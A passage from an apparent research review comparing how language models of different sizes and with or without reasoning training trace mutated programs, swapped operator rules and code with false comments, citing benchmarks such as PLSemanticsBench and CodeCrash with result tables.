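Accuracy rose at every step up in size except one, where it fell from 68.7% to 68.0%. Reversion did not fall as steadily. In Qwen2.5-Coder, it fell from 7B to 14B and rose from 14B to 32B in all three collections. On list functions, the 32B model was 3.1 points more accurate than the 14B model and reverted 3.7 points more often. Both rates could rise because slips fell from roughly 7% of answers to under 1%. Nearly all of the 32B model's errors on those functions were reversions, compared with about three quarters of the 14B model's.

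On the older LeetCode problems, DeepSeek-Coder showed a pattern similar to that of the hypothetical Model B. Its accuracy rose by 8 percentage points and its reversion rate by 11, while other errors fell from about 65% of answers to about 46%.

As with the redefined constants, a model can only revert to an original answer that it could give. DeepSeek-Coder-7B got 29.8% of the unmutated programs right, and the 33B model got 46.8%. Dividing each model's reversion rate by that accuracy gives 62% for the smaller model and 64% for the larger one. The larger model could give more of the original answers, but it was hardly more likely to revert to one of them. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the same calculation gives 23%, 16% and 23% for its three sizes, so the rate still rises from 14B to 32B after the correction, but only back to the smallest model's level.

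With at most 112 list functions behind each figure, these differences of under 4 points could also easily be due to chance. GPT-4o reverted less often than the cheaper GPT-4o-mini on list functions (16.0% against 28.5%), which would suggest that scale helps if GPT-4o is the larger model, but OpenAI publishes neither model's size. The safest reading is that larger models made far fewer slips but showed no consistent trend in how often they reverted.

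### Results by reasoning training

QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B both come from Alibaba's Qwen team and have the same number of parameters, but only QwQ has reasoning training. Its reversion rate on list functions was 3.0%, against 26.1% for the Coder model. On LeetCode, the rates were 2.0% against 18.3% for the older problems and 3.3% against 13.3% for the newer ones. No increase in model size within either family changed the rate by nearly as much. The Coder model also wrote out its steps, so written steps alone can't explain the gap.

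Age is harder to rule out. QwQ appeared four months after Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and every reasoning-trained model in the study came out in 2025, while the others date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models also improved without reasoning training. Reversion on list functions fell from 54.0% for DeepSeek-Coder-33B to 26.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is nearly the same size and came out a year later. That drop is slightly larger in percentage points than the one from Qwen2.5-Coder to QwQ.

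More recent training data is unlikely to explain why reversion on list functions fell from 16.0% with GPT-4o to zero with o3-mini, because both models have a training data cutoff of about October 2023. However, o3-mini ran at high reasoning effort, and OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training between the two models. Testing a single model with its reasoning on and off would leave the fewest such differences.

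Reasoning training made reversion rare in DeepSeek-R1 but did not eliminate it. On LeetCode, R1 traced 95.8% of the older mutants correctly and reverted on 3.6%, so most of its few errors were reversions. These results are similar to those of the invented Model C.

All of these programs are short. The LeetCode solutions have at most 800 characters and execute at most 1,000 of Python's internal instructions. On unaltered programs, the strongest setting in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* scored 16 points lower when the runs were longer, so the near-perfect tracing in 2025 may not hold for longer mutants. It is unknown whether longer runs would also bring back reversion in reasoning-trained models.

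### Choosing between the original and the mutant

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues put both versions of a program in one prompt, labelled A and B. The model had to pick the one it was more confident about and predict its output. The researchers did not mention mutations in the prompt, and they ran each pair in both orders so that a preference for A or B would cancel out.

On list functions, every model picked the original more often than the changed version. The two DeepSeek-Coder models picked it 79% and 83% of the time, and the three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder picked it 91%, 94% and 97% of the time. The reasoning-trained models picked it 95% to 99% of the time. On the sampled programs, all ten models picked the original close to 50% of the time, as expected if neither version looked more familiar.

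| Model | Picked the original list function | Correct when it picked the mutant | Reversion when it picked the mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 83.0% | 33.3% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 94.4% | 42.3% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 96.8% | 40.0% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 98.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.0% | 95.7% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

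(The figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B add up to more than 100% because reversion leaves out true-or-false outputs.)

The preferences suggest that textbook code is still more familiar to reasoning-trained models than the changed version. If so, in terms of the log-odds equation for redefined constants, their low reversion comes from more weight on the code as written rather than from a weak prior. However, the prior in that equation is over outputs, and a preference between two programs is only indirect evidence about it. A model might pick the original `slice` simply because it makes sense as a slicing function.

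The last two columns rest on very few answers. With 112 functions, three inputs and two orders, QwQ can have picked the mutant at most seven times, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B about twenty times. The first experiment, where models had no choice of program, is better evidence that reasoning-trained models trace mutants well. The Qwen models' high reversion here may also be partly because the original is in the same prompt, and a model loses track of which program it chose.

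### Mutated CRUXEval functions

In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) altered the short functions of CRUXEval in five ways. They flipped operators, changed numbers or truth values, replaced strings with random characters, swapped the branches of conditionals, or routed a function call through a new wrapper that does the same thing. In one function, `sort(reverse=True)` became `sort(reverse=False)`. They gave models from the Phi, Llama and GPT families either the changed code or the original program followed by a diff (a list of edited lines).

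Accuracy fell when models were given the changed code, and fell further when the change was given as a diff. Each kind of change can be applied to only 30% to 57% of the functions, so the researchers also compared scores on the same functions before and after the change, and the drop remained. They take the drop as a sign that models had partly memorised CRUXEval, which is public. If they are right, a familiar program can mislead a model even when the function is just named `f`.

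The drop doesn't establish that, because Xu and colleagues did not count reversions. They kept any mutant that ran without error, including those whose output was unchanged, and the wrapper is designed to leave the output unchanged. Some of their changes could also cause ordinary mistakes. Random letters are harder to copy than a word, and a diff requires the model to work out the edited program before tracing it. The prompt asked for only the answer, without written steps, which makes mistakes even more likely.

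### Tests of newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the reversion test on models from 2026. The nearest study, *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026), kept the logic of CRUXEval's functions and changed their inputs, with ten new inputs for each of 684 functions. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 99% on both old and new inputs, and GPT-5 Nano about 97%, but GPT-5.2 fell from 99.1% to 79.6%. These scores don't show how many of GPT-5.2's wrong answers repeated the output for the original input. The study used each model's default settings, so the three may have reasoned for different lengths of time.

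Some of the new inputs made the functions crash, and Spiess and colleagues tested those cases separately. A model that predicts an ordinary value for a program that crashes has made something like an intent-driven error, since the programmer presumably didn't mean the program to crash.

| Model | Named the right error, usual prompt | Named the right error, prompt that mentions errors |
|---|---|---|
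| GPT-5 Nano | 72.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.6% | 98.2% |

The usual prompt calls for a value to complete a line of code and doesn't list a crash as a possible answer. Adding one sentence and one solved example removed most of the failures, much as a single example did for PaLM on Resisting Correction. GPT-5.2 could evidently predict most of these crashes but had been answering only which value would complete the line.

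*Neural Change Prediction* (2026) applied many mutations to one program, recorded each new output and trained a model on the results. A version of GPT-4.1 trained this way predicted the effect of a new single mutation with 95% accuracy. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning-trained model, so examples from the same program can make up for much of the lack of reasoning training, though a model reviewing an unfamiliar file has no such examples.

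GPT-5.2's failures in the test-writing study by Haroon and colleagues may be weak evidence of how well it would trace a mutant, because writing a test encourages the model to judge what the code should do.

### Natural bugs

A random mutation can produce code that no programmer would write. In one of the LeetCode mutants, `y += 1` becomes `y -= 1`, and the program stores its first result at position −1, which in Python means the end of the list. A natural bug usually comes from a misunderstanding. It may look more plausible, involve several lines, or show up on only a few inputs.

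Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, used natural bugs, though in programs written by models. They collected incorrect solutions that still passed weak checks, such as a tenth of the tests, and asked models to predict the programs' outputs without the task descriptions. For inputs on which a program failed its test, they counted how often the model gave the output of a correct solution. This is the same measure as reversion, with a correct solution in place of the unmutated original.

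CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 often gave the correct solution's output, sometimes more often than the buggy program's actual output. GPT-4 did so much less often, but still in a sizable number of cases. The models were far more accurate when the same kind of faulty program still returned the right result, so untidy code alone can't explain their errors. Inputs that expose a bug may also be harder for other reasons, such as being unusual cases. The open models made these errors even though their prompt included a solved example of literal tracing, in which a function named `add_one` adds 2 and the answer for 17 is 19.

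One of GPT-4's errors shows intent entering a written trace. A function meant to check that brackets match begins like this:

```python
def correct_bracketing(brackets):
    if ")" in brackets:
        return False
```

For the input "()", the condition is true and the function returns `False` immediately. GPT-4 noted that the string contains ")", added that it comes only after "(", and concluded that the function would not return there. The condition doesn't check the order of the brackets, but a working bracket checker would have to.

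DeepSeek-Coder-33B favoured the intended result on both these natural bugs and the mutated list functions, so the effect doesn't depend on random mutation. Gu and colleagues tested no reasoning-trained models, which did not yet exist in early 2024, so their study can't show whether the gain from reasoning training carries over to natural bugs.

Two studies that used other tasks included bugs written by people. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had models finish partly written programs. One dataset contained flipped operators, and the other contained bugs from contest submissions. When the given code was correct, the models' completions passed the tests 41% to 55% of the time on the first dataset and 24% to 38% on the second. When it was buggy, they passed at most 3.1% and 4.3% of the time. The researchers conjecture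 that models ignore small changes or default to common patterns, which would also explain reversion. However, the completions had to work around the bug to pass, and a model could fail to do that even if it traced the faulty code perfectly.

In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three models, including GPT-5, on 832 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects. One task was to predict which lines run when a test triggers the bug. They inspected 44 poor predictions by hand, and 39 involved branches such as if-else statements. Some of these may be intent-driven errors, since a faulty condition can send the program down a different branch from the one its author intended. Ordinary tracing mistakes are also likely at branches, and the score can't separate the two because it only records whether the predicted lines match the executed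 ones.

Nobody seems to have measured reversion on bugs written by students. The closest study, *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026), gave 13 models short introductory tracing exercises. The strongest models solved them reliably, while models of up to 14 billion parameters had trouble following the execution. The study also asked models to trace programs wrongly on purpose, as a student with a particular misconception would. Models with extra training on code failed at this because they went back to executing the program correctly. In that exercise, the program is correct and the student misunderstands Python, so a strong tendency to follow Python's real rules makes a model fail. A model needs that same tendency to trace `slice` or `sum_to_n` literally.

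## Execution under altered language rules

Some researchers change Python's rules instead of mutating the program. They give a model ordinary-looking code and tell it that the symbols have new meanings, for instance that `+` subtracts. To trace such a program literally, the model has to follow the rules in the prompt even where they contradict what it learned in training.

### Python that counts from one

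In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1, as MATLAB and R do, instead of from 0. If `x` is `[10, 20, 30]`, then `x[1]` is 20 in Python and 10 in ThonPy. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and PaLM-2 to evaluate programs in each language, using a standard set of short coding problems.

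ThonPy was one of eleven tasks with altered conditions, which also included addition in base 9 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models did consistently worse under the altered conditions, with or without a prompt to think step by step. To check that a model had understood a change, Wu and colleagues also gave it a much easier task, such as fetching one item from a ThonPy list. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the full tasks. Other models sometimes failed the checks, although they could pass them for ordinary Python.

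On most tasks, the models that did best under ordinary conditions also did best under altered ones, which doesn't look like inverse scaling. But the companies had not published the models' sizes, and none of the models had reasoning training.

### A small language with its rules in the prompt

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the idea much further in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, with a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench. Its programs are written in C*, a tiny language related to C. A C* program can declare whole-number variables, assign values to them, do arithmetic, compare, branch and loop, but it has no functions. The prompt includes the complete rules of the language and an instruction to use only those rules.

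The researchers wrote the rules in two styles. The small-step style has 78 rules, each covering one tiny step of execution. Addition takes three of them. One works out the left side, another works out the right side, and this one does the sum:

$$\frac{v_3 = v_1 + v_2}{\langle v_1 + v_2,\ \sigma,\ \chi \rangle \rightarrow v_3}$$

The part above the line is a condition, and the part below is the step it allows. Once both sides of a `+` are plain numbers, this rule replaces the whole expression with their sum. The σ stands for the current values of the variables and χ for the loops the program is inside, and neither affects this step. The other style comes from the K framework, a tool for defining programming languages. This style needs only 36 rules, with a single one for addition, because the framework evaluates both sides automatically.

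Each style comes in three versions:

- **Standard.** All symbols have their usual meanings.
- **Swapped.** Six pairs of operators trade meanings: `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `<=` with `>=`, `==` with `!=`, and `&&` (and) with `||` (or). In the rule above, the condition for a `+` expression becomes v₃ = v₁ − v₂.
- **Unfamiliar.** Every operator and keyword becomes a letter from the Caucasian Albanian script, an old alphabet that hardly ever appears in text. The rules define what each letter does.

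A three-line program shows what the swap does. (The lines that declare the variables are left out.)

```c
a = 10;
b = (a + 4);
c = (b * 2);
```

| Line | Standard rules | Swapped rules |
|---|---|---|
| `a = 10` | a is 10 | a is 10 |
| `b = (a + 4)` | 10 + 4, so b is 14 | 10 − 4, so b is 6 |
| `c = (b * 2)` | 14 × 2, so c is 28 | 6 ÷ 2, so c is 3 |

In the main task, a model must give the final value of every variable, and the answer counts only if all of them are right. Under the swapped rules, the right answer here is 10, 6 and 3. A model that ignores the swap answers 10, 14 and 28. One that applies the swap to `+` but not to `*` answers 10, 6 and 12.

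Before the main task, Thimmaiah and colleagues checked that the models could read the notation by having them match rules to plain-English descriptions, with five options per question. Most models got nearly everything right in all three versions, and the two weakest still scored about 80% to 90%. The main prompt also contains a solved example that adds 10 and 23 to get 33. The template has a slot for the addition symbol, so in the swapped version the example presumably reads `a - b` and still gives 33. If so, the prompt demonstrated the swap before the models had to apply it.

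### Results on short programs

The researchers adapted 162 short programs, with a median length of 19 lines, by hand from C++ solutions to coding problems. They replaced meaningful variable names with random strings, so the names give little hint of a program's purpose. The table gives the percentage of programs for which each model got every final value right. The models without reasoning training wrote out their steps. "R1-distilled" models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

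| Model | Reasoning-trained | K rules: standard | K rules: swapped | K rules: unfamiliar | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | no | 70 | 2 | 48 | 68 | 4 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | no | 77 | 8 | 56 | 69 | 3 | 33 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | no | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 78 | 2 | 38 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | yes | 81 | 2 | 40 | 58 | 2 | 29 |
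| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | yes | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | yes | 88 | 2 | 58 | 89 | 2 | 59 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | yes | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | yes | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

The standard scores don't show that a model used the rules. Without the rules in the prompt, Llama-3.3 70B still scored 75% and GPT-5-mini 100%, because C* is similar enough to C that a model can manage without them. Only the altered versions require a model to read the rules.

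Llama-3.3 70B fell from 75% to 3% when the operators traded meanings, but only to 56% when unfamiliar letters replaced every operator and keyword. The letters required more looking up, because the swap left `=`, `%` and words like `while` unchanged. So the model could evidently find a symbol's meaning in the rules and apply it through a whole program, but it failed when the symbol already meant something else. In terms of the log-odds equation for redefined constants, the rules have to overcome a very strong prior for `+` and almost none for an unfamiliar letter.

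Models score lower with unfamiliar letters, but the rarity of those letters doesn't explain much of the drop. Models may split rare characters into several tokens, which could make them harder to process. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini new symbols that each take up a single token, and its accuracy dropped by less than 3 points.

### Whether the wrong answers follow the usual meanings

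These scores suggest that models reverted to the usual meanings and kept adding when they saw `+`, but this is an inference from accuracy. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many wrong answers matched the result under the usual meanings, the kind of count that Yang and colleagues made for mutated programs.

Other figures support the inference. Under the swapped K rules, Llama-3.3 70B and its R1-distilled version got only 2% to 3% of programs fully right, but a third of the individual variables. A model that ignored the swap would produce a similar pattern, because variables that are only assigned a fixed number, like `a` in the three-line program, have the same value under both sets of rules. However, a model that tried to follow the swapped rules and made mistakes could also get those variables right.

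The researchers also had the four models that lacked reasoning training answer without writing out steps. GPT-4o-mini then got 26% right under the standard K rules and 6% under the swapped ones. With written steps, it got 78% and 2%. If its errors under the swapped rules had been slips, written steps should have removed many of them, as they did under the standard rules. Across the four models and two styles, written steps lowered the swapped score in seven of eight comparisons, by at most 4 points, and never raised it. Under the standard rules, they raised scores by around 40 points or more. This suggests that written steps made these models trace more carefully while using the wrong meanings.

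Some of the wrong answers probably mix the altered rules with the usual ones, such as 10, 6 and 12 for the three-line program. These answers match neither the correct result nor the usual one, so even a count of reversions would have classed them as slips.

A separate task asked models to list the rules needed to execute a single statement, without tracking changing values. Llama-3.3 70B with written steps was right 69% of the time under the standard K rules and 46% under the swapped ones, a much smaller drop than the one from 75% to 3%. Some of those statements contain no swapped operator, and a single statement leaves less room for error than a whole program. Still, the model seems better at identifying a changed rule when asked for the rules than at applying it while computing values.

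### Size and reasoning training

Increasing model size from 14 to 70 billion parameters barely helped when operators were swapped. Under the K rules, the models without reasoning training scored 2%, 8% and 3% at 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, and the R1-distilled models scored 2%, 21% and 2%. Under the small-step rules, all six models scored between 2% and 4%. The 70-billion models are Llama models and the others are Qwen models, so only the 14- and 32-billion results compare sizes within the same family. The 21% score also varied the most of any in the table, with a standard deviation of 5 points across three runs.

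Scores this close to zero can't show whether larger models revert more, because if a 14-billion-parameter model already ignores the swap nearly every time, a larger one can't do much worse. Size made a large difference to the R1-distilled Qwen models when the new rules used unfamiliar letters, which did not compete with old rules. Accuracy rose from 40% in the smaller model to 72% in the larger one under the K rules, and from 29% to 77% under the small-step rules.

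The effect of reasoning training varied between models. DeepSeek made the R1-distilled Llama 70B from Llama-3.3 70B, so the two models are the same size and have much the same knowledge. The extra training raised accuracy under the standard K rules from 75% to 88%, but left it at 2% to 3% under the swapped rules, in which `+` means subtraction. By contrast, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the swapped rules on 79% and 97% of programs.

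One possible explanation is that the R1-distilled models learned from another model's written reasoning, while QwQ and the models from OpenAI and Google had reinforcement learning. A model that copies worked solutions to ordinary problems may learn to write out steps without learning to check them against unusual instructions. The comparison doesn't settle this, because the two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, one distilled and one trained with reinforcement learning, scored 21% and 71% under the swapped K rules but only 3% and 7% under the small-step ones. The larger gap between QwQ and Gemini under the small-step rules must have some other cause, and Google doesn't publish Gemini's size or the details of its training.

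QwQ scored 71% with the K rules but only 7% with the small-step rules, which is odd because it handled the small-step rules well when the letters were unfamiliar (86%). The notation may partly explain the drop. K rules label real arithmetic with a special marker, so a swapped rule plainly turns `+` into a marked subtraction. The small-step rules use the same signs for the symbol in the program and for the arithmetic, so a swapped rule has v₁ − v₂ above the line and v₁ + v₂ below it, which a model could easily misread or take for a misprint. But o3-mini did better with the small-step rules than with the K rules (63% against 41%), so this can't be a general explanation. The way a prompt writes its rules evidently has a large effect on some models' performance, and a single score for "following the rules" hides that.

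### Longer programs

Thimmaiah and colleagues tested their three best models on two sets of longer programs. A language model translated one set from contest solutions in C++. A fuzzer, a tool that generates random programs for testing compilers, produced the other. The fuzzer's programs have no purpose, so a model can't be misled by what they were meant to do. The figures are percentages under the K rules.

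| Programs | Median lines | Model | Standard | Swapped | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 106 | QwQ-32B | 83 | 31 | 61 |
| Translated | 106 | GPT-5-mini | 96 | 76 | 86 |
| Translated | 106 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 85 | 91 |
| Fuzzer-generated | 794 | QwQ-32B | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| Fuzzer-generated | 794 | GPT-5-mini | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| Fuzzer-generated | 794 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 26 | 49 |

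Even Gemini, which almost never failed on short programs, fell from 69% to 26% on the fuzzer's programs when the operators were swapped. Part of this drop comes from the strict scoring, since one wrong variable makes the whole answer wrong and these programs have dozens. When each variable is scored separately, Gemini fell from 94% to 53% under the swap, but only to 85% with unfamiliar letters. Most of the drop therefore came from the swap rather than the length of the programs.

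A small error rate per step would be enough to produce the fall. The median fuzzer program executes 86 assignments. If the swap adds an independent chance q of an error at each assignment, the share of programs that the model still gets right is (1 − q)^86. Setting this equal to 26/69 gives q of about 1.1%, or one extra error in roughly 90 assignments. The same calculation for the translated programs, which execute a median of 62 assignments, gives about one in 600. The runs are of similar length, so the higher rate probably comes from the fuzzer's long, complicated expressions, which give a model many operators to reinterpret in each line.

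Gemini's results suggest that models that rarely revert on short programs could revert more often on longer ones, but the extra errors could instead be slips caused by having to translate every operator.

### Predicting whether a program halts with an error

One objection to PLSemanticsBench is that it requires models to do a lot at once. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, October 2026), by many of the same researchers, tests a simpler task using the same language and the same three versions of the rules. The model only has to say whether a program runs successfully or halts with an error and, if it halts, which rule it violates.

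The researchers took 491 working C* programs and made five broken copies of each, for a total of 2,946 programs including the originals. Each copy has a different error: a `break` outside any loop, a `continue` outside any loop, a division by zero, a modulo by zero, or an undeclared variable. They tested only open models, but in several sizes per family. The table covers the short human-written programs under the K rules, again in percent. All models wrote out their steps.

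| Model | Standard | Swapped | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 94 | 76 | 54 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 99 | 79 | 77 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 32 | 25 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 69 | 49 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 96 | 74 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99 | 81 | 72 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 91 | 69 | 81 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 |

This seems at first to contradict the earlier study, because swapped operators did less harm overall than unfamiliar symbols. Across all models and both styles, with and without written steps, the median drop on these programs was 19 points for swapped operators and 32 for unfamiliar symbols.

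The choice of errors can explain most of the reversal. Marinov and colleagues rewrote each program to suit the swapped rules, so a division by zero appears as `(3045 * 0)`. A model that ignores the swap would treat this as multiplication and predict success. The other four errors don't depend on a swapped operator, because `%`, `break`, `continue` and variable declarations keep their usual meanings, and most working programs still appear to work under the usual rules. A model that ignored the swap but made no other mistakes would therefore miss about one category in six and score around 83%.

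The best models scored between 77% and 81%, slightly below that level. Accuracy on division by zero also dropped under the swap. So these scores are what one would expect from models that recognise errors well and almost entirely ignore the swapped operators. The unfamiliar symbols, by contrast, replace `break` and `continue`, words that give away two of the five errors in the other versions, so the models had to look them up.

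From the 3-billion to the 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, accuracy rose from 54% to 91% with unfamiliar symbols, but only from 76% to 79% with swapped operators, still below the 83% a model could score without attending to the swap. Written steps had a similarly uneven effect, raising the 14-billion model's accuracy from 32% to 91% with unfamiliar symbols and from 75% to 79% with swapped operators. Larger size and written steps both helped the models apply new rules but did not visibly help them give up old ones. Qwen2.5-Coder fits this pattern less neatly, since its 32-billion model did slightly worse than its 14-billion model with unfamiliar symbols under the K rules, though better under the small-step rules.

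The scoring strictly requires the right rule number. The R1-distilled Qwen 32B lost credit on one program because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, though it correctly described a remainder by zero. On the fuzzer's programs, the same model's score fell from 89% to 58% under the swap, a larger drop than the division errors alone can explain. A model that misreads comparisons in a long program may also misjudge which parts of it run.

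### How closely this resembles tracing a bug

To execute code with swapped operators or to trace a bug, a model must follow what the prompt specifies at every step, even when the habitual answer is easier. But the habits differ between the two tasks. A strong prior about what Python's symbols mean helps a model trace the bug in `sum_to_n` but causes errors when the operators are swapped.

This can explain why o3-mini never reverted on mutated list functions but got only 41% of programs right under the swapped K rules. A model can interpret ordinary Python very reliably but do poorly with a language in which `+` subtracts. Low scores on PLSemanticsBench are therefore weak evidence that a model would misread buggy code. High scores are better evidence of literal tracing, since Gemini could hardly have reached 97% without checking the symbols against the rules.

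It is also unclear whether the errors count as intent-driven, because Thimmaiah and colleagues describe their swapped programs both as unchanged programs under new rules and as programs transformed to suit those rules. Under the normal rules, one of their programs adds the even numbers from 3 to 8 and gets 18. Its loop runs while `i <= r`, with `i` starting at 3 and `r` equal to 8. If the text stays the same after the swap, `<=` means "at least", so the loop never starts and the right answer is 0. A model that answers 18 has given the intended result, just as with a bug. If the researchers rewrite the condition as `i >= r`, the program still adds the even numbers under the new rules, and 18 is correct. A model that ignores the swap then answers 0, which nobody intended, and one that guesses the program's purpose gets it right.

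Most of these models failed even though the prompt stated the new operator rules, as it had stated the swap of Python built-ins. Some of the models that failed could match each changed rule to its description.

The two tasks come closest when a program itself redefines an operator, which many languages allow. Thimmaiah and colleagues give an example in Python:

```python
class X:
    def __init__(self, v):
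        self.v = v
    def __add__(self, other):
        return X(self.v - other.v)

print((X(10) + X(3)).v)
```

The method `__add__` tells Python what `+` does to objects of this class, and here it subtracts, so the program prints 7. If a programmer typed the minus sign by mistake, this is the kind of one-character bug that mutation produces, and a model that answers 13 has made an intent-driven error. The class is also an example of a swapped operator, with the new rule a few lines above where the program uses it. The researchers offer the class only as an illustration and ran all their tests in C*, so they did not measure how often models would answer 13.

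## Misleading names and comments in code

The name `sum_to_n` correctly describes the function's purpose, but the code has a bug. Researchers can create a similar mismatch without changing the logic by giving a working function a false comment or a misleading name. Python ignores comments and runs a function the same way whatever its name, so a model that traces literally should give the same answer before and after the change.

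### CodeCrash

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran this experiment on 1,279 output-prediction problems. Of these, 800 are short CRUXEval functions named `f`. The other 479 come from LiveCodeBench and use 85 human-submitted LeetCode solutions with descriptive function names. It tested 17 models without reasoning training and three with it.

The researchers first removed any existing comments, then altered each program without changing what it returns. Some of the examples below come from the LiveCodeBench function `minimumCost`, which returns 2 for the string "0011".

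| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral names | `minimumCost(s)` becomes `f(Var_1)` |
| Roundabout conditions | `if a != b:` becomes `if (lambda: a != b)():` |
| Dead code | a `while False:` loop, which never runs |
| False comments | `return ans  # This function maps any input directly to zero` |
| False print statements | `print('This loop merely checks conditions without altering outcomes.')` |
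| False hint | `return ans  # The return value is 3` |

GPT-4o wrote the false comments, print statements and hints. The comments and print statements come from a set of generic claims, such as that a variable does not affect the result, and the researchers kept only claims that contradict what working code does. For each program's hint, GPT-4o received the correct answer and replaced it with a wrong one that looked plausible for the code.

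Lam and colleagues report most results as the share of its normal accuracy that a model lost, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 25%. They averaged four conditions: the three structural changes combined, false comments, false print statements and false hints. The 17 models lost 23.2% on average when they answered at once, and 13.8% with chain-of-thought prompting. (The preprint also has a weighting that counts the structural changes as half of the average, which gives 13.7% for the second figure.)

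Written steps helped most against false hints, where they cut the average loss from 20% to 6%. They helped least against false print statements, where the loss fell only from 24% to 20%. A model that writes out each step tends to copy the printed messages into its trace and may then treat them as true. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, worked out the counts that one function would return, then answered with an empty list because a printed message had described the output that way. Because written steps also raised normal accuracy, the loss from print statements grew slightly in percentage points, from 13.3 to 14.6, even though the relative loss fell.

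A correct trace did not always lead to a correct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet traced a function that finds the longest alternating stretch in a list, and its written steps correctly raised `ans` to 4. But the last line of the code contained a false hint that the return value is 3, and Claude ended its trace by giving the final value of `ans` as 3. Without the hint, Claude wrote the same steps and answered 4.

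Following a false comment can lead to a correct answer. In a second task, the models had to find an input that would produce a given output. False comments raised their accuracy by about 4% when the models answered immediately. In one case, GPT-4o inferred from the comments that most operations had no effect, so it chose an input that triggered none of them, and that input happened to give the required output.

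Replacing the names with neutral ones lowered the models' scores by 2.4 percentage points on CRUXEval, where the functions already had uninformative names, and by 8.2 on LiveCodeBench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 73.8% to 57.1%. The models answered immediately, and the drops suggest that they had been using the names to guess the output. Guessing this way works when the code is correct, but it fails on buggy code such as `sum_to_n`.

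### Results by size

The table gives the share of normal accuracy that two model families lost to false comments and false hints.

| Model | False comments, at once | False comments, written steps | False hints, at once | False hints, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 21% | 25% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 23% | 16% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9% | 10% | 13% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 22% | 37% | 7% |
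| Qwen2.5 14B | 37% | 35% | 14% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 24% | 19% | 20% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 15% | 7% | 25% | 7% |

When the models answered immediately, false comments reduced accuracy less with each increase in model size. Lam and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, but their other results are less consistent. In Qwen2.5, the accuracy lost to false hints fell sharply from 7B to 14B and then rose again up to 72B, on both problem sets. When the models wrote out their steps, false comments reduced accuracy most in the mid-sized models of both families, and false hints reduced it by about the same amount in all the models.

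Among closed models, whose sizes are unpublished, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o lost less accuracy than the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Google's Gemini models were the exception. When they answered at once, accuracy fell on average over the four conditions by 21% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 23% for the more capable 1.5 Pro and 31% for the newer 2.0 Flash. When they wrote out their steps, the order reversed, with drops of 21% for 1.5 Flash, 9% for 1.5 Pro and 7% for 2.0 Flash.

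Newer training could matter as much as size. Llama 3.3 70B has as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B, but with written steps it lost 8% to false comments, compared with 23% for the older model and slightly more than 8% for the 405B model. Extra training on code had mixed effects. Without written steps, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost less than the ordinary 32B model to false hints (14% against 20%) but more to false comments (28% against 24%).

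The general improvement with size doesn't show that larger models would make fewer intent-driven errors on buggy code, because here the prior is on the side of the right answer. In `minimumCost`, the name, the familiar algorithm and the code itself all lead to 2, and only the hint leads to 3. The balance for a false hint is therefore

$$\log \frac{P(3)}{P(2)} = \text{pull of the hint} - \text{pull of the code as written} - \text{pull of the prior}$$

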